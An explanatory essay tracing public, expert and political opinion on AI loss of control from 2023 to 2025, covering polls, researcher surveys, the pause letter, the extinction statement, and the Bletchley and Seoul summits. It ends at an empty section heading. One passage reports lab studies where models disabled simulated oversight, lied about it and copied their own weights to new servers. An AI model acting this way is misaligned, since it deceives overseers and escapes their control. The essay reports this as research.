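# How opinion on losing control of AI shifted from 2023 to 2025

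## What loss of control means and what polls recorded

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised the possibility, but for decades few people outside the field gave it much thought. Between 2023 and 2025 it became a political subject, and opinion about it seemed to turn three times. In 2023, researchers and company executives signed public warnings, and governments met to discuss them. Over 2024 and early 2025, many politicians and commentators treated the fear as over and talked instead about AI's economic promise. The fear returned in 2025 as companies released AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or code, with little human direction.

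"Opinion" here means the views of five groups, which did not all change in the same way: the public, AI researchers, the leaders of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), governments, and commentators. Pollsters have surveyed the public often and AI researchers occasionally. The evidence for the other three groups is mostly what they said, signed and enacted.

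### The definition, and what it leaves out

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025, described loss of control as hypothetical scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The report is the standard reference on the subject. It reviews research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers.

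A year later Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, changed the second half of the definition, which had depended on whether people could see a way to regain control. Regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such events, adopts the new version because it limits the term to catastrophic cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stays close to the old one.

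The two documents also differ on how control might be lost. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. The Singapore document includes both. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets an even lower threshold, requiring only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no shared definition clear enough for widespread practical use, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries.

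Loss of control is a different risk from misuse, in which a person controls the system and uses it to do harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write malware, or a terrorist might use it to design a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as one category and place loss of control in another, malfunctions. They acknowledge that the two can overlap, because someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control.

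Extinction, by contrast, is an outcome that either loss of control or deliberate misuse could lead to, though both could stop well short of it. Some experts take seriously the possibility that loss of control would end in human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also lists dystopian futures and the complete marginalisation of humanity as possible outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control would require three conditions. AI systems would need certain capabilities, such as deceiving overseers, planning over long periods and copying themselves to new computers. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against human control, either because someone told them to or because training had left them with goals nobody intended. Finally, people would have to deploy them with enough access to do damage.

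The evidence in that edition comes mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The edition describes these as early signs, well below the level that loss of control would require, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. It adds that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It came out in February 2026, before the incidents of that summer. It also reports wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, and attributes this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them.

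### The poll record

Polls rarely capture these distinctions. They are also hard to compare over time. According to Our World in Data, a research publication, most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots, and long-run, comparable data is rare. Three American survey series cover most of the period.

In the first series, the online pollster YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) gives the results for two polls in April 2023 and one that November, and YouGov (2025) gives those for March and June 2025. The latest results, from September 2026, are in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the second series, Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally (*American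 Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). In the third, Gallup tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). A dash in the table means that the pollster's summary doesn't give the sample size.

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question and format | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race; last of three AI questions | 46% |
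| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Same concern, with eight other possible causes; skipped for people who called it impossible | 46% |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same concern, as a daily question | 43% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | — | Same concern | 37% |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Same concern, in a longer survey about AI | 43% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | — | Same concern | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
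| Pew Research Center | 1–7 November 2021 | — | More concerned than excited; wording described AI as programs that learn human tasks | 37% |
| Pew Research Center | 12–18 December 2022 | — | More concerned than excited; no description of AI | 38% |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August 2023 | — | As in 2022 | 52% |
| Pew Research Center | 12–18 August 2024 | — | As in 2022 | 51% |
| Pew Research Center | 9–15 June 2025 | — | As in 2022 | 50% |
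| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | As in 2022 | 52% |
| Gallup | 2023 | — | AI does more harm than good | 40% |
| Gallup | 2025 | — | AI does more harm than good | 31% |
| Gallup | 2026 | — | AI does more harm than good | 39% |

The series match for 2023 but differ afterward. Pew's figure rose 14 points between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the following summer. Most of the increase came from people who had previously felt equally concerned and excited. After that it barely changed, with four readings in a row between 50% and 52%. YouGov's and Gallup's figures both fell and later recovered, but Gallup's was still at its low in 2025, when YouGov's rose again.

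The public's general unease about AI, as Pew measured it, held steady while the politics of AI swung towards opportunity. But the fear of extinction and the belief that AI does more harm than good receded for a time. Pew's overall figure also doesn't show how trends differed by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while most of the rise among older people had happened by 2023.

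### How much of the movement is chance

YouGov's figure for extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025, from 37% to 43%. Whether that is a real change depends on sampling error, the variation that arises because a pollster questions a thousand people and not the whole country. YouGov gives the June poll a margin of about 4 points either way. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is larger than either, because both samples can miss:

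√(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points

The six-point gap is only just more than 5.7. YouGov also rounds to whole numbers, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from about five to seven points. The rise is probably real, but it is not strong evidence by itself.

The second April 2023 poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for comparing it with the March 2025 poll about 5 points. Worry fell nine points between the two polls, so the decline was probably real. The difference between April 2023 and June 2025 is only three points, so the public may have been just as worried in mid-2025 as in spring 2023.

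Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two survey waves of about 1,300 people each. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share expecting AI to affect the United States negatively fell by 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6, a shift large enough to be clear in samples of this size.

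Margins of error account only for chance in who is sampled. YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel and weights the answers to match the population. Some of its waves sampled all adults and others only adult citizens. The first April 2023 poll asked about extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism, YouGov changed the format within days and again got 46%. That is reassuring, but it is a single test, and the changes may have cancelled out. Removing the alarming preamble should have lowered concern, while listing specific causes of extinction may have raised it. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it, which is inconsistent unless naming a cause makes people more worried. The absolute level of these figures is therefore less reliable than a large change between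 waves.

Other questions also suggest that Americans became more pessimistic about AI in early 2025. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June, a 13-point increase that is far outside the margin of error. But the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact also rose by about five points each after March. Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general, and fear of extinction seems to have risen along with these other concerns.

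### Misuse, machines and party

None of the three series measures opinion on loss of control separately. Only YouGov's mentions extinction, and a respondent who worries about extinction may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot or of a machine that nobody can switch off. Two one-off polls come closer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults by YouGov for Yahoo News, in which 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some people evidently expect humans to lose control of AI without being destroyed by it.

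In the other poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between two concerns. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. The university released the poll that September, after warnings about rogue agents. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Figures like this last one include a lot of worry about misuse, so they don't measure the share of Americans who fear losing control.

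National totals also don't show the political split that began to develop after 2023. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, YouGov found. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the overall share must have risen, mostly because of liberals. On a broader question that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

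### Belief and salience

People can believe that something is dangerous and still care more about prices or health care. Pollsters use the word "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) measured both belief and salience among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters surveyed, 25% held the belief without putting AI in their top two, and about 2% did both.

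The 27% is far below the 53% in the Yahoo poll seven months earlier. The two polls sampled different populations and used different questions, and no other poll suggests that fear halved in between, so the gap mostly reflects those differences in method.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it.

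Low salience helps explain how politicians could change their tone in 2024 without an obvious backlash. Large numbers of voters can support a measure without punishing politicians who ignore it. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about the pause and found 57% to 61% in favour, even when the question included the critics' case.

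### What AI researchers thought

The main evidence on researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first, from June to August 2022, had 738 respondents from two conferences. The second, in October 2023, had 2,778 from six venues. Researchers from the added venues gave similar answers to the rest, so including them should not have changed the results much.

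The change between the two surveys was in the expected timing. Respondents in 2022 gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and in 2023 that date moved up to 2047.

Their estimates of catastrophe look steadier. One question in 2023 asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording includes loss of control that leaves people alive, which YouGov's does not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from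 advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every wave, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2016 as in 2023.

Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Because only 15% of those contacted responded, others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the AI Impacts post that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Her reply addresses the concern about bias better than it addresses van Erven's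 objection. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much reasoning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). The survey is good evidence that worry was common in the field by 2023, though it is only weak evidence of how large the risk is.

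AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Its series therefore had no published results on what researchers thought during the months when politicians and commentators were declaring the fear finished. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that a different survey had found more than half of the researchers questioned in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey asked about policy, not probability, so it cannot show whether their estimates of the danger had risen since 2023.

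## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. In 2023 prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies said publicly that they took the risk seriously, and governments responded.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* traces the news coverage that followed. It is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who thinks the fear of AI is overblown. Journalists first wrote about copyright in AI-generated images and students using ChatGPT to cheat. By her account, the turning point came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot.

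In mid-March OpenAI released the model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, followed with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March and became public about a week later. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also asked for lasting regulation, including new authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm.

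The pause letter justified its call for a pause with a series of questions about propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. The last question was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at Berkeley) and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories, who included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Its list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but none of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some early signatures were false, including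 those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

Six months later, Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* found that no major company had paused, and Meta and Anthropic had both released new models. But the letter had come up at a US Senate hearing, and the European Parliament had sent a formal reply. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Hurst that the next buzzword after "generative AI" might be "agentic AI".

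The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but kept going because they feared their competitors. That view gained some support in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

### The extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world, left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 of them.

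This time the company heads signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, along with executives from Microsoft, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement didn't call for a pause, a law or a regulator, which is probably why people who had not signed the March letter could support it. It also didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people worried about engineered pathogens could sign alongside people worried about losing control of AI.

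### Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is mostly about familiar harms: fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition, along with risks to national security. Loss of control appears later, in the definition of the powerful models that companies had to report to the government. One of the three dangerous abilities in that definition is "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), called all three somewhat speculative, but saw early signs of them in the best models of the day. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

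Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They said that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that a system does what people want it to do. They also said there was potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

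The Declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commenter on a forum for people concerned about such risks noted that the Declaration stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover, but found the wording slightly better than expected and graded it "maybe B+". The governments agreed to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024, but took on no binding duties. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

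### Surprise at the new models

The fear spread quickly because progress had outrun expectations, according to Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said that three years earlier most experts had thought AI with a general command of language was decades away, and then GPT-4 arrived. People hadn't worried much about losing control, he said, because they assumed they had decades to solve the problem.

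AI Impacts' surveys fit this account well. As a group, researchers in 2023 expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than researchers had in 2022. That made the danger more urgent, even though their estimates of the chance of catastrophe barely changed.

Americans' general unease about AI also rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT came out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the wider debate: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and concern followed. ("Existential risk" covers extinction and other permanent catastrophes for humanity.)

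Surprise explains less well why people began talking about extinction in particular. ChatGPT astonished people in December 2022, but newspapers were still writing about homework then. The discussion turned to extinction with the Bing episode and the warnings from well-known scientists and executives.

### Permission to voice the fear

Tegmark's second explanation was that many people were already anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to "make people feel safe having the conversation".

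The Center for AI Safety had a similar aim. The preamble to its statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The announcement of the *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without losing respectability. Hinton's reason for leaving Google is consistent with this.

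Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the pause letter had "helped normalize" talking about deep fears of AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought it had done harm, telling Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, the people they most needed to persuade.

The researcher surveys are consistent with Tegmark's account, since private estimates of the chance of catastrophe stayed level while public warnings multiplied. But he was judging the success of his own letter, and the people who signed it may not have been hiding a fear of extinction.

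Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), questioned signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. Of the 37 who contributed, 21 spoke with the students and the rest filled in online forms.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Most worried about nearer problems, such as misinformation, job losses,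 emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few firms. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

Still, many of these people had a concern that is close to loss of control but doesn't depend on believing in an apocalypse. Nearly all of them were worried because developers don't understand how their own models work. Alessandro Saffiotti, who runs a robotics laboratory in Sweden, said people were building systems too complex to "understand and control", and might use them anyway in ways that affect human lives.

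Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. About a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and they sought out colleagues from MIT. Their figures can't show what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence of that belief. The letter seems to have made people feel free to say that AI was moving too fast, whatever their reasons. The May statement is better evidence on extinction, because its signatories had nothing else to endorse.

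### Industry and its funders

Other critics thought that companies and wealthy donors had promoted the fear for their own benefit. Some of the earliest were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter cites. They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. On 31 March they responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

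Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues more broadly that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating those firms.

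Kayser-Bril (2026) developed this into an account of the whole episode in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives drew attention to possible future harms just as politicians were preparing to regulate discrimination and deepfakes, whereas tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then didn't observe it, and that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement that September and praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. Within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

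Weiss-Blatt blamed donors more than companies. By her count, organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. One of them, Open Philanthropy, provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025).

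These two accounts conflict. Kayser-Bril thinks the fear helped companies escape regulation, while Weiss-Blatt complains that it led to extreme proposals for regulation. Some evidence supports each account.

The timing of von der Leyen's remarks fits Kayser-Bril's account but doesn't establish anyone's motive. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. Altman's request that Congress license the most powerful systems is also a reason for suspicion, because licensing can protect established companies from new competitors.

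The pause letter called for regulators, audits and liability, which counts against the claim that the warnings were a way to avoid regulation. The Future of Life Institute wanted the AI Act to cover models like GPT-4, and Brakel complained that technology companies were lobbying against this. In June 2023, after both public warnings, the European Parliament backed its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28. The industry also did not agree on a message. Meta's leaders rejected the extinction statement, although they had as much to lose from regulation as their rivals.

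Donors' money helps explain why organisations were ready to write letters, find signatories and brief politicians when ChatGPT appeared, but not why the surge came in 2023, nine years after the spending began. Warnings about existential risk were also poorly suited to winning over the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Such warnings may have worked better on officials, whom the study did not test.

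### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

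The researchers divided participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

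The first group mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, which counts against the idea that extinction stories distract people from those harms. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

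The second experiment did give some evidence of distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the correction this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). When the larger third experiment repeated the question, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke.

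This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least straight after a few headlines. But Gebru and her co-authors were mainly worried about what regulators and the public debate would concentrate on, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The Biden order suggests that officials could deal with both kinds of risk in one document, though an official with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each. Huw Price, a philosopher who signed the pause letter, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

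### Three camps at Bletchley

That question of priorities came up throughout the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, teaches at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government. He attended the first day and described three camps in the school's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

The people mockingly called doomers thought existential risk was approaching. Russell had made their case before the summit, arguing that humans were for the first time deliberately trying to build something cleverer than themselves, and looked likely to succeed. The optimists expected great benefits and fairly mild drawbacks. Meta sent LeCun to make the scientific case for this view and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, to make the political one.

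Martin counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who were in between but closer to the optimists. They saw AI as a set of useful technologies that brought separate problems, each with its own remedy. They didn't consider AI safety a single problem, because protecting workers from disruption has little in common with keeping military systems under human control. They wanted companies to make systems secure from the start and to be liable when they failed to.

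Martin thought even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the practical dispute was about how to divide limited effort. He drew a comparison with his own field, where governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a catastrophic attack that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. He feared the same mistake with AI. The comparison holds only if loss of control, like the cyber catastrophe, turns out to be close to non-existent, and the camps disagreed about whether it would.

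Sunak struggled to satisfy everyone. According to one newspaper headline, he told people not to be alarmist about AI while admitting that it could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, did not dismiss existential risk but made clear that Washington was focused on practical measures. Martin expected world leaders would eventually have to decide whether to centre policy on the doomers' concern, which they had not yet done at Bletchley.

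## 2024 to early 2025: the backlash from Seoul to Paris

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff demanded his return, and four days later the company agreed to rehire him. Over the next fifteen months, governments and many commentators turned their attention from AI's dangers to its economic promise.

### The OpenAI board crisis

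The people involved in Altman's dismissal have mostly not described it as a fight over safety. It looked like one because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founders had designed the board partly to keep the company from producing dangerous systems. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development.

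The new board wanted to keep Altman, so it had reason to welcome that finding. But people who had voted to remove him gave similar accounts in 2026, at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former board member, described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest.

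The crisis is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's directors feared losing control of AI, but it weakened a safeguard. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when Altman returned. Sutskever changed sides, hoping to keep the company together. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team together, left OpenAI in May 2024. The team was looking for ways to align highly capable AI before anyone built a system that people could not control. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare reported that OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. These departures are much better evidence of a dispute about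 catastrophic risk than the board crisis was.

Leike's warning reached far fewer people than a similar one two years later. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) found the two posts nearly identical and attributed the difference in audience to Coxon's reach and a changed political climate.

### Two verdicts in one week at Seoul

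The week Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* announced that accelerationists, who think AI's benefits are so large that slowing it down would do harm, had won. OpenAI had lost its last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release products fast, and every competitor had adopted the same approach.

Days later, on 21 and 22 May, South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit. That week the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month "that the AI safety movement died". His Bloomberg column also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He thought the movement had peaked with the pause letter. Since then, leading senators had produced a plan that favoured AI research and an American lead over China, and the big companies had all released better models. Stock markets were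 at record highs, which Cowen thought unlikely if the end of the world were near. He also noted that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now expected AI to add very little to world output.

Cowen's evidence about politics was stronger than his evidence about risk. Share prices are a poor guide to extinction, because an investor who correctly predicts it would have no time to use the profits. Acemoglu's forecast was about economic growth, and someone who doubts that AI will add much to growth can still want developers to slow down. Cowen did not oppose safety work, but he expected companies to make AI safer by releasing it and fixing problems as they appeared, as people had done with computers and the printing press. He had drafted the column before some of the trouble at OpenAI, according to Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). In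 *AI #65*, an edition of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that few such claims had been worse timed.

The Seoul summit produced more specific promises than Bletchley had. Attendance was down and the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but ten countries and the European Union agreed that their AI safety institutes would work as a network (CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*). Twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024) reported the signing alongside Cowen's obituary for the movement.

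### What the companies promised and what they did

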